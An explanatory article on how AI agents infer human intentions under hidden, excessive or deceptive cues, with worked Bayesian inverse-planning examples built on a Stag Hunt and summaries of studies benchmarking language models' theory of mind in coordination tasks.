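# How AI agents infer human intentions when information is hidden, excessive or deceptive, and what this does to coordination

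## What is an intention, and why does joint work depend on reading it?

Intention recognition is working out what someone is trying to do from their movements, words and earlier choices. People do it all day, mostly without noticing, when they step aside for a stranger in a corridor or pass a tool before anyone asks for it. AI agents (programs that carry out a task over many steps, on a screen or through a robot body) need the same skill when they work alongside a person, because people rarely say everything they want.

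*Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a personal assistant built on a language model, with access to its user's calendar and email. The user asks it to organise a busy week and states some of her preferences. The assistant has to infer the rest from her past behaviour, and to distinguish lasting preferences from temporary constraints. Moving a routine appointment on a wrong guess does little harm, but moving an important meeting could do much more.

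A cue is anything observable that bears on what a person intends, such as a glance, a step to the left, a remark or a choice they made last week. Psychologists use the term theory of mind for the wider ability to attribute beliefs, goals and intentions to others and use these to predict their behaviour.

### Intention, desire, goal and plan

When people work together, it matters whether a partner merely wants to do something or has settled on doing it. Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, gives the example of a man who wants to play basketball today and also wants to finish a paper today, but knows he can't do both. It is rational for him to want both, but not to intend both. Bratman traces the difference to what intentions are for. People are "planning creatures" who settle some questions in advance so that they and others can plan around the answers. Intentions can serve this purpose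 only if the person could carry them all out together, given what he believes about the world. Desires don't serve this purpose, so they don't have to be compatible in this way.

Suppose the man decides to finish the paper. His goal is the state of affairs he is trying to bring about, which is a finished paper. His plan is the series of steps he will take to get there, which are to write the last section after lunch, check the notes and send it off by six. (Computer scientists usually use "plan" in this sense, as Albrecht and Stone do in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2018), while Bratman uses it for the state of mind of having a plan.) His intention is the goal together with his commitment to reaching it that way. He still wants to play basketball, and by three o'clock that may be the stronger desire. Commitment distinguishes an intention from a desire that is merely the strongest,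 a point the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) credits to Bratman among others. A friend organizing a game for four o'clock therefore learns almost nothing about whether the man will come from hearing that he would love to play.

Cohen and Levesque's *Intention is choice with commitment* defines commitment by the conditions under which an agent may drop a goal, which makes it something a programmer can specify. In the version given in Levesque, Cohen and Nunes's *On Acting Together* (1990), an agent has a persistent goal if it believes that some state of affairs does not yet hold, wants it to hold eventually, and keeps wanting this until it believes that the state has come about, that it never will, or that the reason for pursuing it no longer applies. An agent intends an action if it has the persistent goal of having done the action, knowing throughout that it was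 doing it.

An intention is worth reading largely because of those exit conditions. An observer who knows that the man intends to finish the paper can predict that he will look for another copy of his notes if the first goes missing, and that he will be free once the paper is finished. Neither prediction follows if the observer knows only that he would like to finish it.

Behaviour is an imperfect guide to intention, even when nobody is hiding anything. Someone who intends to walk home by the shortest route may take a wrong turning and head somewhere else. In an example from Bratman, a player tries two difficult video games at once, one with each hand, and in each he has to steer a missile into a target. He knows that the machines are linked so that he cannot hit both targets, but he tries for both because that improves his chance of hitting one. He hits the first target. Bratman argues that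 he hit it intentionally but cannot have *intended* to hit that target in particular, because by symmetry he would also have had to intend to hit the other, and he knew that he could not hit both. An observer who watched only one hand would wrongly infer that he intended to hit that target in particular.

### What the person wants the observer to think

The same movement can carry different information depending on whether the person making it cares about the observer. Goldman, Geib and Miller (1999), in *A New Model of Plan Recognition*, repeat a distinction that Cohen, Perrault and Allen drew in 1981. In *keyhole* recognition, the observer watches someone go about their business. In *intended* recognition, the actor cooperates by acting so that the observer will understand. *Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models* (2020) lists another setting, "obstructed" (or *adversarial*) recognition,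 in which the actor knows about the observer and deliberately gets in the way. Keyhole recognition also covers an actor who knows that someone is watching but doesn't care.

Suppose a woman crosses a room toward two doors that stand close together, and she swings wide to the left. If she is unaware of the observer, her path is weak evidence that she is heading for the left door, since she may only be avoiding a chair. If she wants the observer to know where she is going, the same path is strong evidence, because she would exaggerate the curve to make the left door obvious. If she wants to mislead the observer, it may favour the right door or be no evidence either way. By Bayes' rule, a movement is evidence for a goal to the extent that it is more likely under that goal than under the others. That likelihood depends on both where she is going and what she wants the observer to believe.

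*Communication in Action* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2020) presents a formal model of two kinds of actor. An *instrumental* actor plans only for effects on the world, such as a tied shoe. A *belief-directed* actor plans with a combined model of the world and the observer's inferences. For example, a father teaching his daughter to tie her shoes slows down, exaggerates and repeats the important step. An observer who assumed he was only trying to get the shoe tied would think him clumsy, while one who recognized a demonstration would take each pause as a sign of which part matters.

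People do seem to make this switch from context. In *People infer communicative action through an expectation for efficient communication*, Royka, Chen and colleagues (2022) showed participants a moving point that represented a person walking, and asked how likely the walker was to be trying to communicate with someone watching from above. Odd, roundabout paths in open space got an average rating of 4.64 out of 7. When the researchers added borders that gave the walker a practical reason to take the same paths, the average fell to 2.99. A replication gave 4.92 and 3.06. The results show that people don't infer intent from the shape of a movement alone. They don't show that people go on to decode the message correctly, because participants only judged whether there was one.

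Hostile actors exploit the same dependence. *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments* (2018) covers both hiding and revealing a goal. An actor who wants to hide a goal chooses actions that fit several goals, the true one and some decoys, while an actor who wants to reveal it chooses actions that fit as few as possible. An actor may need to do both with a single movement, as when a footballer signals a move to a teammate while hiding it from a defender. *Signaling Friends and Head-Faking Enemies Simultaneously* (2019) works out plans for this case.

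Most of the technical work, however, concerns the keyhole setting. Albrecht and Stone found in 2018 that the vast majority of methods assumed the actor was unaware of the observer. *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* (2025) makes the same assumption, giving the example of a high-altitude drone watching targets on the ground, and leaves actors who know about the observer to future work. The assumption suits human-AI teams poorly, because a person who shares a task with an agent knows the agent is there and often tries to help it understand, or at least expects it to.

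### Opacity, occlusion, overload and deception

Reading an intention can go wrong in several ways, and they need separate names because a cure for one may do nothing for another.

*Opacity* means that an observer cannot inspect a partner's beliefs, goals and reasoning and has to infer them from outside. The clearest case is a partner in plain view whose motives are unknown. Goldman and colleagues give the example of a space station crew member who opens an access panel and starts a generator. Those two actions begin both a procedure for increasing the power supply and a procedure for raising the oxygen level, so an observer who sees them perfectly still cannot tell which she intends. Every partner is opaque to some degree, and people and machines are opaque to each other. Mirsky and colleagues consider reasoning about others whose beliefs and goals are only partly observable a foundational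 challenge for agents that deal with people.

*Cue occlusion* occurs when a cue exists but is blocked or out of the observer's range. For example, a partner behind a wall may have turned back for a missing tool, which anyone standing next to her would see. A second camera would solve this problem, but it would not reveal the crew member's motives. Occlusion also makes it harder to draw conclusions from not seeing an action. If time passes on the space station and the observer never sees anyone start the oxygen generator, the power explanation becomes more likely only if the observer would have seen it happen. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) includes such gaps in its definition of goal recognition, the task of working out which of several possible goals someone is pursuing. In that definition, the observer receives some of the actions, in order, and has no information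 about the ones in between.

In *overload*, the observer has more information, or more possible goals, than it can sort reliably. Suppose a helper can see everything a cook does while making two dishes. If each of ten actions could belong to either dish, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways to divide the actions between them, and an eleventh action doubles that number. Albrecht and Stone note that inference over complex hierarchies of actions often faces this kind of exponential growth. Better sensors may make the problem worse by adding more to interpret.

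*Deception* is acting or speaking so that an observer comes to hold a false belief, here about an intention. The simplest form is a feint. For example, two partners have two boxes left to carry. One bends toward the heavy box, the other goes to hold the door for him, and he picks up the light one instead. The partner at the door had a clear view and only two possibilities to weigh, but still misread his intention and became more confident than before. Deception doesn't require a false statement either, since, as Mirsky and colleagues point out, someone can steer another person's decision by choosing which true facts to disclose.

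Conflicting interests give parties a motive to deceive each other. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head toward each other and each wants the other to swerve. Each gains by convincing the other that he will drive straight on, whatever he actually intends, so neither has much reason to believe what the other says he will do.

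### When doubt is enough to stop cooperation

Dafoe and colleagues show when partners who want the same outcome can coordinate without reading each other's intentions, and when they can't. In one of their games, two researchers each choose between problem C and problem D. One strictly prefers C, and the other is happy with either, provided they work together. The second researcher may pick D in the mistaken fear that the first will, and then both lose. Knowing the first researcher's preferences is enough to prevent this, since the first does better with C whatever the second chooses.

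This is not enough in the Stag Hunt. Two hunters choose separately whether to hunt a stag, which takes both of them, or a hare, which either can catch alone. These are one hunter's payoffs in the version that Dafoe and colleagues use, and the other's are the mirror image.

| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt stag | 1 | −1.2 |
| Hunt hare | 0 | 0 |

Both hunters like the joint stag hunt best, and both may know this about each other. Let *p* be the probability, in one hunter's estimation, that the partner will go for the stag. Hunting stag is then worth, on average,

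*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (−1.2) = 2.2*p* − 1.2.

Hunting hare always yields 0, so stag is the better choice only if 2.2*p* is greater than 1.2, which means *p* must be above about 54.5%. A hunter who thinks the partner is 50% likely to turn up expects to lose 0.1 by hunting stag, and so hunts hare. A partner with the same doubt also hunts hare. Neither is selfish or confused about the payoffs. Each gets 0 instead of 1 because neither could tell what the other had decided to do.

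The threshold is the loss from being let down, divided by the sum of that loss and the gain from success. If the loss doubles to 2.4 and nothing else changes, a hunter needs to be about 71% sure of their partner before choosing the stag. Near the threshold, even a modest cue can change the decision. With the original loss of 1.2, a cue that raises *p* from 50% to 60% changes the expected value of the stag from −0.1 to +0.12. This simple model assumes one round, no talking and hunters who care only about the average payoff, whereas real partners usually have more information.

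The Stag Hunt ends with a single choice, but most joint work lasts longer and so has more time to go wrong. Each partner has to keep believing in the other's intention while ambiguous things happen. Levesque and colleagues describe two drivers, A and B, who set out in convoy, with A leading until B knows the way home. Both intend to do their part, and each knows that the other does. Then A makes a turn, and B wrongly concludes that A is lost and makes other plans. Or B pulls over with engine trouble, and A assumes that B now knows the way and drives on. The arrangement can fail even if neither driver would make such a mistake, because B, with the engine failing, may be afraid to stop in case A misunderstands. Levesque and colleagues conclude that the drivers' individual intentions are not enough to make a convoy.

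On this account, the two drivers lack a commitment to keep each other informed. Levesque and colleagues define joint commitment so that a partner who privately discovers that the goal has been reached, or cannot be, may stop pursuing it but takes on the goal of making sure the other knows. With such a commitment, B has to signal before turning off for home. Until then, if A can't see B's headlights in the mirror, A can take that as a reason to slow down and wait.

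## How does a machine infer a goal from behaviour?

A hunter who must be at least 54.5% sure of a partner before going after the stag needs a way to estimate how sure to be. One common method is inverse planning, in which an observer works out which goal would make someone's actions sensible. This reverses ordinary planning, which starts with a goal and finds actions that would reach it. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) proposed the method as a model of how people understand each other, and engineers use the same calculation to help machines interpret people.

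### Inverse planning step by step

The observer begins with a list of candidate goals, here the stag ground and the hare ground. It can't infer a goal that isn't on the list. It then gives each goal a prior, the goal's probability before the observer has seen anything. The prior might reflect how often this hunter chose stag in the past, and an observer with no information can give each goal a prior of one half.

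Next, the observer needs a model of how someone with each goal would act. The usual assumption is that people tend to take shorter routes to what they want, measured in time, distance or effort. For each goal, the observer finds the length of the shortest route that includes everything the person has done so far, and subtracts the length of the shortest route they could have taken from the start. The difference is how far the person has gone out of their way if that is their goal.

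Bayes' rule combines the two. The observer multiplies each goal's prior by a number that shrinks as the extra cost grows:

posterior ∝ prior × exp(−*b* × extra cost).

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the last step is to divide each result by the sum of all the results, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) uses this form, with equal priors, as a benchmark for its own method.

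The number *b* measures how rational the observer assumes the person to be. If *b* is 0, the exponential equals 1 for every goal, so the observer learns nothing from the person's movements. If *b* is large, a small detour almost rules a goal out. Masters and Sardina (2017), in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition for Path-Planning*, say that values between 0 and 1 suit an observer who doubts that the person is being rational. According to *Imagination-Augmented Deep Learning for Goal Recognition* (2020), designers tune *b* to how efficient they judge the person to be. The value also depends on the units of cost, so an observer who switched from minutes to seconds would have to divide *b* by 60 to get the same answer.

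### The hunter on the track

Suppose a track runs past the hunters' camp, with the stag ground ten minutes to the north and the hare ground ten minutes to the south. One hunter watches the second hunter leave camp and walk north for a minute. This wastes no time if the second hunter is after the stag, but if he is after hares, he has to turn back and his trip will take twelve minutes instead of ten.

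| | Stag ground | Hare ground |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Cheapest trip from camp (minutes) | 10 | 10 |
| Cheapest trip that includes the minute north | 10 | 12 |
| Extra cost | 0 | 2 |
| exp(−*b* × extra cost), with *b* = 1 | 1 | 0.135 |
| Posterior | 0.88 | 0.12 |

The posterior for stag is 1 ÷ 1.135, or 0.88, well above the threshold of 0.545. The observer should therefore join the stag hunt, which is worth 2.2 × 0.88 − 1.2, or about 0.74 on average, compared with 0 for hunting hare. A second minute of movement north would raise the posterior to 0.98.

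The decision doesn't depend much on *b*, which could fall to about 0.1 before the observer should stay with hares. A different prior can change the decision, though. If the observer had started out thinking that this partner chose stag only 10% of the time, the same minute's walk would give a posterior of 0.45, which is too low to justify switching to stag.

The minute the partner has already walked counts equally against both goals, so it cancels out. The observer needs to know only how far each ground is from the camp and from where the partner is now. Masters and Sardina show that an observer can rank destinations this way without knowing the route someone took. They suggest that airport security could work out in advance the spots in a terminal where a person's presence most strongly indicates that they are heading to a particular gate, and watch those spots instead of tracking everyone.

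### From plan libraries to learned models

Earlier systems mostly relied on a plan library, a list of known ways to achieve each goal. The program matched observed behaviour against this list. *Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models* describes these systems as very fast and accurate, but writing the library takes a lot of time and expert knowledge.

*Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2010) replaced the library with a description of each action's effects and cost, from which an ordinary planning program can construct plans as needed. Ramírez and Geffner's 2009 method was too strict because it kept a goal only if some perfectly efficient plan for it contained the observed actions. In one of their examples, someone wanders across a grid with six possible destinations, and the route doesn't fit an efficient path to any of them.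 The 2009 method would reject all six, whereas the 2010 method ranks them. The highest-ranked destinations change during the walk until only the true one stands out.

To get this ranking, the program computes two costs for each goal, the lowest for any plan that includes the observed actions and the lowest for any plan that doesn't. A goal scores well if the first cost is only slightly higher than the second, and better still if it is lower.

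This comparison can separate goals that the extra-cost formula treats alike. Suppose someone in an open field, who can't move diagonally, takes a step forward. One possible destination is straight ahead, and two others are ahead but off to the sides. The step is on a shortest path to all three, so the extra cost is zero for each. But someone heading straight ahead had to take that step to avoid a longer trip, while someone heading for a side destination could have moved sideways first without lengthening theirs. Ramírez and Geffner's method therefore favours the destination straight ahead. Masters and Sardina proved that the two measures agree whenever the observed path is already longer than the shortest one, and argue that the remaining difference hardly matters in route-finding. Their curve differs slightly from the plain exponential and would give the hunter a posterior of 0.81 instead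 of 0.88.

All this planning takes time. In one of Ramírez and Geffner's tests, the program had to work out which of 20 words someone was spelling with lettered blocks. When the program saw every move, a planner that always found an optimal plan took about 35 minutes per problem and placed the true word among the most likely every time. A planner with a four-minute limit did equally well. One that stopped at the first plan it found took 53 seconds but succeeded in only 73% of problems.

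The method also simplifies by considering only the best plan for each goal. If a goal has four equally good plans and only one includes an observed action, the action should have a 25% chance, but the formula gives it 50%. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* adds that the calculation assumes every goal is still within reach, so it can't account for someone who has made an irreversible mistake.

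Neural networks can skip planning and learn from recorded examples to map observations directly to intentions. *Inferring Human Intent and Predicting Human Action in Human–Robot Collaboration* (Hoffman, Bhattacharjee and Nikolaidis, 2024) compares this with the Bayesian approach. A Bayesian model is easier to interpret, because it specifies how strongly each observation bears on each goal, but its outputs depend heavily on the designer's assumptions. Neural networks require fewer assumptions and are often more accurate. However, they need good data about people, which is hard to collect for specialized work, and their outputs are hard to explain.

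Hoffman and colleagues also point out that people adapt to the robots they work with, so any inference about them soon goes out of date. Some methods can cope with changing goals. In *Intention Inference in a Dynamic Multi-Goal Environment*, Ong, Quieta and Basura tested a Bayesian model on people steering a nurse around a simulated hospital, where new emergencies could arise at any time. They report that it predicted the players' intentions and paths very well.

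*Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Collaboration via Probabilistic Intent Inference* (Lin, Ghoreishi and colleagues, 2025) combines Bayesian inference with learning. The system keeps a running posterior over which subtask a person is heading for and passes it to an agent that has learned by trial and error how to help. Its measure of rationality differs from *b*. It assumes that the person usually takes the best action and otherwise picks at random from all the available moves, which makes a ruinous mistake as likely as a trivial one. With four possible moves and a rationality rate of 0.8, the best move has a probability of 0.85 and each of the others 0.05. Under the exponential formula, people make serious mistakes less often than minor ones.

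### Adding words to actions

The observer can treat a remark as evidence in the same way as a step, by asking how likely someone with each goal would be to make it and multiplying the odds by the ratio of those likelihoods. After the minute's walk, the odds are about 7.4 to 1 in favour of stag. Suppose the partner then says that he could do with a big dinner, and that a stag hunter is three times as likely to say this as a hare hunter. The odds rise to about 22 to 1, which gives a posterior of 0.96 for stag. If a hare hunter were instead three times as likely to make the remark, the posterior would fall to 0.71, which is still above the threshold.

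Hoffman and colleagues describe an assistive system by Jain and Argall that uses a Bayesian framework to combine several sources of information, including the user's nonverbal actions and how near the user is to each possible target.

Simple multiplication works only if the remark doesn't change how the observer should interpret the walk, but often it does. If the partner says that he left his knife a little way up the track, he would start by walking north whichever animal he was after. The walk is then no evidence for stag, and the posterior goes back to 0.5. An observer who considered the remark and the walk separately might see nothing in the remark that favoured either animal, and so wrongly stay at 0.88.

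### Why behaviour alone can't settle the question

The calculation has assumed so far that the partner tends to choose the shorter route. If he tends to choose the longer one, so that *b* is −1, the minute's walk north gives stag a posterior of only 0.12. A hunter who wants hares and prefers longer routes behaves exactly like one who wants the stag and prefers shorter routes, so watching him for a hundred more mornings wouldn't help. An observer who thought both types equally likely would never be more than 50% confident of either.

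Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a general version of this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a reward function (what the person wants) and a planner (how the person turns those wants into actions). For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. This holds even if the observer knows what the person would do in every possible situation, so more observations would not solve the problem. The problem results from opacity, because the observer can see what people do but not the wants and reasoning behind it.

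A machine cannot identify a person's goal just by choosing the simplest explanation of their behaviour, because some of the simplest explanations are absurd. One is that the person wants nothing and acts by rote. Another is that the person wants to do exactly what they do at every moment, and so never makes a mistake. It also takes almost no extra length to reverse a reasonable explanation, by supposing that the person wants the opposite and always acts against their own wishes.

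Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a reasonable explanation of someone's behaviour has to be longer than the absurd ones because human biases are detailed. For example, irrelevant numbers can influence how much people will pay, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. An accurate account of a person would have to include facts like this. This part of their argument is informal, and they present it as a conjecture, partly because nobody has precisely defined a reasonable explanation.

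Yet people judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share prior assumptions that they didn't learn from observation. They hope that a machine could start with a few such assumptions and learn the rest from data. Inverse planning already assumes a short list of goals and a positive *b*, which excludes the perverse hunter. This seems safe for most joint tasks.

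Richer evidence can also help, but only with assumptions about what it means. If the partner groans on arriving at the hare ground and says that he took a wrong turning, he probably wanted the stag. But groaning and talking are behaviour too, and a person could groan when pleased. The observer has to assume that people mostly groan at disappointments and mean what they say. With that assumption, one remark can reveal a goal that repeated observation of silent behaviour could not. Even then, people's reports aren't fully reliable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people assess their own values differently depending on the order of the questions.

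In practice, mild habits are a bigger problem than perversity. Suppose the partner starts each day with a three-minute stroll north before he turns back to hunt hares. The formula treats detours as random slips, so by the third minute it gives a posterior probability of more than 0.99 that he is hunting stag, and it makes the same error the next day. The stroll might be a bad habit or something he enjoys, and an observer can't tell which from his path. But an observer who remembers where he ended up on earlier mornings can correct the forecast.

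### Do language models have a working theory of mind?

A language model can guess at someone's intentions without an explicit prior or a value for *b*. Many researchers have tested whether it can also track what other people believe, which inverse planning requires too. A partner who wrongly thinks the stag has moved south will walk south to hunt it, and an observer who compares his route with the stag's real location will mistake him for a hare hunter.

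The standard test of this ability is a story about a false belief. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, Anne moves the marble to a box, and the question is where Sally will look for it. Language models often answer such questions correctly, but researchers disagree about how much this shows. The models may have seen many similar stories in training, or they may be using a more general skill. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) examines the internal workings of an open model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and repeats some of the analyses on a second model. It identifies components that track whether a representation, such as a belief or a photograph, still matches the current state of the world. The paper concludes that general mechanisms matter a great deal in these tests, but leaves open whether the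 models also have some that are specific to beliefs.

In joint work, a model must be able to act on what it infers. *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured both inference and action on the same tasks. Small teams of agents work in a simulated house, where each agent knows different things, can enter only some of the rooms and can send only a few messages. One agent might know which cabinet a bowl belongs in, while only its partner can reach the bowl. The researchers kept only tasks that agents could complete when they all had full information, so that failures would reflect trouble dealing with differences in what the agents knew.

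On the harder half of the benchmark, none of the seven models completed any task in all three of its attempts, yet on average they correctly answered 45.0% of the questions about their partners' knowledge. The gap is smaller but still large when both figures refer to single attempts, in which the models completed between 3.3% and 8.3% of the tasks. A breakdown in sharing or using knowledge caused 37 of the 40 failures that the researchers examined. In one case, an agent told its partners which cabinet to use only after they had put the object on the wrong one.

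These results don't show that models in general understand more than they can act on. The researchers generated the hard tasks largely from examples that current models had failed, so low scores were likely. On the standard tasks, four of the seven models did better at acting than at answering questions, although two of those four scored below 6% on both. Gemini-Flash completed 42.5% of the tasks but answered 27.5% of the questions correctly.

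*From Belief Inference to Task Action* (Yin, Guo et al., 2026) separates the steps more finely. In its household tasks, a model reads a history of who saw and heard what, and answers questions about each person's beliefs. In other runs, it has to coordinate the work itself. The study sometimes supplies the correct beliefs to test whether a model can use them. All figures in the table are percentages.

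| Model | Beliefs identified correctly | Says where a person would look, given their beliefs | Completes the task | Completes the task, given correct beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 49.3 | 100.0 | 12.5 | 20.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 60.3 | 99.1 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 62.8 | 100.0 | 55.0 | 75.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 71.2 | 100.0 | 95.0 | 92.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 99.4 | 100.0 | 92.5 | 97.5 |
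| GPT-6.1 Sol | 94.7 | 100.0 | 95.0 | 100.0 |

The smaller Qwen models could predict where someone would look but could not use these predictions to coordinate. In 35 of 40 runs, the 9B model never assigned anyone a job. The three strongest models completed nearly all the tasks, so they mostly did not have this problem in this setting. Claude did so despite getting more than a quarter of the belief questions wrong, which suggests that a model can succeed at a task without fully knowing what everyone thinks.

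Yin and colleagues also tested scheduling, where a model had to propose the best set of meetings from each person's point of view. On matched cases, Claude identified every person's beliefs correctly but found the best plan only 67.9% of the time. Supplying the correct beliefs helped but didn't fix the problem, so some of the failure was ordinary difficulty with scheduling. The overall scores are also a weak measure of perspective-taking, because a planner that ignored everyone's point of view and used the true calendars would have been right in 96.1% of cases. In the 19 cases where the point of view changed the answer, Gemini was right every time, while Claude and GPT were each right 10 times. That is a small sample, and the researchers ran each task with a single random seed.

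Knowing what a partner doesn't know seems especially hard. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) had pairs of models try to pick the same word from a list of four without communicating. Suppose one plays a chef and the other a gardener, and the words are "oven", "spade", "herbs" and "time". If each knows the other's job, "herbs" is the natural choice. If only the chef knows the other's job, both should choose "spade", because the gardener has no reason to think of cooking. If neither knows, "time" is the only neutral option.

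Gemini 3.1 Pro coordinated as expected almost every time when at least one player knew the other's job. When only one player knew, most of the other 13 models did so only about 20–30% of the time, compared with roughly 6% for random choices. When neither player knew, even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled unless the prompt told it to consider what the other player knew. The comparison somewhat favours Gemini 3.1 Pro because it wrote the ten scenarios and 12 of the other models were fairly small open ones.

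Models that process images show a similar weakness. *Belief Without Behavior* (2026) tested 16 of them on tasks that required nonverbal signals. Telling a model how deeply to reason about its partner's beliefs did not reliably change its behaviour. Most models couldn't produce signals that pointed in a consistent direction, and when the signals were usable, their partners failed to act on them.

If a model can identify what its partner is doing but doesn't act on that knowledge, a separate program can prompt it to. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (Goel, Ellendula and colleagues, 2026) describes such a program for Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game widely used to test teamwork. The program keeps a probability for each thing the partner might be doing, such as chopping or washing up. It predicts the partner's next small movements under each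 possibility, based on how the agent itself moves, and then updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule. If one possibility has a high probability but the partner does something very unlikely under it, the program interrupts the language model and asks for a new plan.

Goel and colleagues compared this agent with ProAgent, a language-model planner that lacks the Bayesian component. In an open kitchen, the two agents correctly identified their partner's activity 79% and 78% of the time. But even when ProAgent had identified the activity correctly, it chose or continued an unsuitable job in 41% of decisions, compared with 20% for the new agent. In a kitchen whose layout forced the partners to depend on each other, the gap was much smaller, with 47% for ProAgent and 42% for the new agent.

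Using the posterior to interrupt the agent and trigger a new plan seems to matter more than giving it to the language model as text. With one group of partners, the agent scored 1,080 with neither, 1,190 with only the text, 1,405 with only the interruptions, and 1,533 with both. The scores varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations above 400, so the exact differences are uncertain. All the partners were programs, and agents trained specifically for the game still did better in most settings.

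## What happens when the relevant cue is hidden from view?

Suppose trees surround the hunters' camp, so one hunter can't see which way the other goes. The partner still walks north for a minute on his way to the stag ground, but the observer's posterior stays at the prior of 0.5 instead of rising to 0.88. Because 0.5 is below the threshold of 0.545, the observer hunts hares. The partner waits at the stag ground and loses 1.2, although he wanted to cooperate and did nothing ambiguous.

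If the partner is equally likely to go either way, a clear view raises the observer's average payoff from 0 to 0.37. When he sees the partner head north, he joins the stag hunt, for an average of 0.74, and otherwise he hunts hares and gets 0. But hiding a cue does harm only if the cue could have changed the decision. An observer who starts out 90% sure that the partner will hunt stag loses nothing when trees block his view, because even seeing the partner walk south for a minute would leave the posterior at 0.549, just above the threshold for joining the hunt.

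### When seeing nothing is evidence

A cue can be missing by chance or for a reason. If fog hides the partner on half of all mornings, whichever way he walks, the cue is missing by chance. Seeing nothing is then equally likely under both goals, so the observer is right to keep the probability of each at 0.5.

Suppose trees line the north track, while the south track crosses open ground. The observer misses 90% of walks north but only 10% of walks south. If he knows the partner has left camp but has seen nothing, the odds are 9 to 1 that the partner went north. The posterior for stag is 0.9, slightly higher than if he had watched the partner walk north for a minute. An observer who treats the trees like fog stays at 0.5 and hunts hares, giving up a stag hunt worth 0.78 on average.

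The same mistake can distort what the observer learns about the partner over time. Suppose the partner goes north on 50 of 100 mornings and south on the rest. The observer sees only 5 of the trips north but 45 of the trips south, and concludes that the partner hunts stag 10% of the time. With a prior that low, the observer would keep hunting hares even after a clear view of the minute's walk north, as in the earlier example. Another hundred mornings would make the observer more confident in the wrong figure.

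The observer can correct the figure by dividing each count by the chance of a sighting, since 5 ÷ 0.1 and 45 ÷ 0.9 both give 50. This requires knowing where the trees block his view. A robot with a map can often work out where walls block its view, but the problem is harder when the person's own action causes the gap, as when a hand covers the object it is picking up. If the partner keeps to the trees to hide, the chance of a sighting depends on what he wants the observer to believe, which makes it a case of deception.

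### Recognizing a goal from scattered actions

Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi (2019), in *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning*, measured how well a program recognizes an actor's goal when it sees only some of the actor's actions. The program uses landmarks, which are facts that must hold at some point in every plan for a goal. To put block A on block B, for example, a robot hand must at some point hold A while nothing sits on B. The program lists the landmarks for each candidate goal, works out which landmarks the actor must already have reached, and picks the goal or goals furthest along. The table gives the percentage of problems in which the true goal was among its picks.

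| Share of actions seen | Stacking blocks (20 possible goals) | Moving containers at a dock (about 7) | Attacking computer servers (15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 39.9 | 36.9 | 62.8 |
| 30% | 50.6 | 60.7 | 94.2 |
| 50% | 65.1 | 66.6 | 99.1 |
| 70% | 84.7 | 89.2 | 100 |
| 100% | 100 | 100 | 100 |

In these runs the program picked just over one goal on average. When it also accepted goals that scored within 20 percentage points of the best one, its accuracy given 10% of the block moves rose to 86.4%. But it then named nearly nine of the twenty goals, which would give a helper little to act on.

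The table sorts problems by how many actions were missing, but which actions were missing can matter more. In one of Pereira and colleagues' examples, an actor stacks lettered blocks to spell RED, and the other candidates are BED and SAD. The first four of the six moves put D on the table and E on top of it, which BED also requires. An observer who sees only those four moves has seen two-thirds of the plan but can't tell RED from BED, while one who sees only the fifth move, in which the actor picks up R, can tell them apart.

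A program may also get the right answer for a poor reason. A second version of Pereira and colleagues' program gives more weight to landmarks that few goals share. Given only the two moves that lift E off another block and put it on D, it scores RED at 0.58, SAD at 0.44 and BED at 0.42. RED is correct, but BED needs both moves just as much. RED scores highest because block R was free from the start, and the program counts that as progress.

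### How people make up for a blocked view

People also fall back on their expectations when a cue is missing. In *Action Anticipation*, Duarte, Raković and colleagues (2018) showed 55 people short videos of an actor who picked up a ball and then either gave it to one of three people or placed it on the table in front of one of them. Some videos stopped once the actor's eyes had moved toward the target. Others continued until the head had turned or the arm had started to move. When only the eyes had moved, viewers identified the correct action out of six 50% of the time, compared with 16.7% by chance. They identified the direction 85% of the time (33% by chance), but whether the actor would give or place the ball only 60% of the time (50% by chance).

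That last figure combines two different results. From the eyes alone, viewers recognized placing 85% of the time, but they did worse than chance on giving. When the clips ended before any cue appeared, most viewers chose placing. Much of the 85% may therefore reflect viewers' expectations rather than anything they saw in the actor's eyes.

People in a live interaction can do more than guess when a cue is hidden. In *Different effects of visual occlusion on interpersonal coordination*, Kodama, Shimizu and Fujiwara (2024) studied 52 pairs of friends, recording each pair in two six-minute conversations, one in plain view and one with a partition between them. The researchers tracked movement with software and measured the longest stretch over which the two people's movements followed a shared pattern. With the partition, this measure rose from 65.85 to 95.90 for the head and fell from 278.00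 to 272.15 for the rest of the body.

The gain in head coordination and the loss in body coordination were both statistically significant, but the loss was only about 2%, which is very small compared with the differences between pairs. Another measure, of how much the movements matched overall, showed no significant change for head or body. The evidence is therefore stronger for the gain than for the loss.

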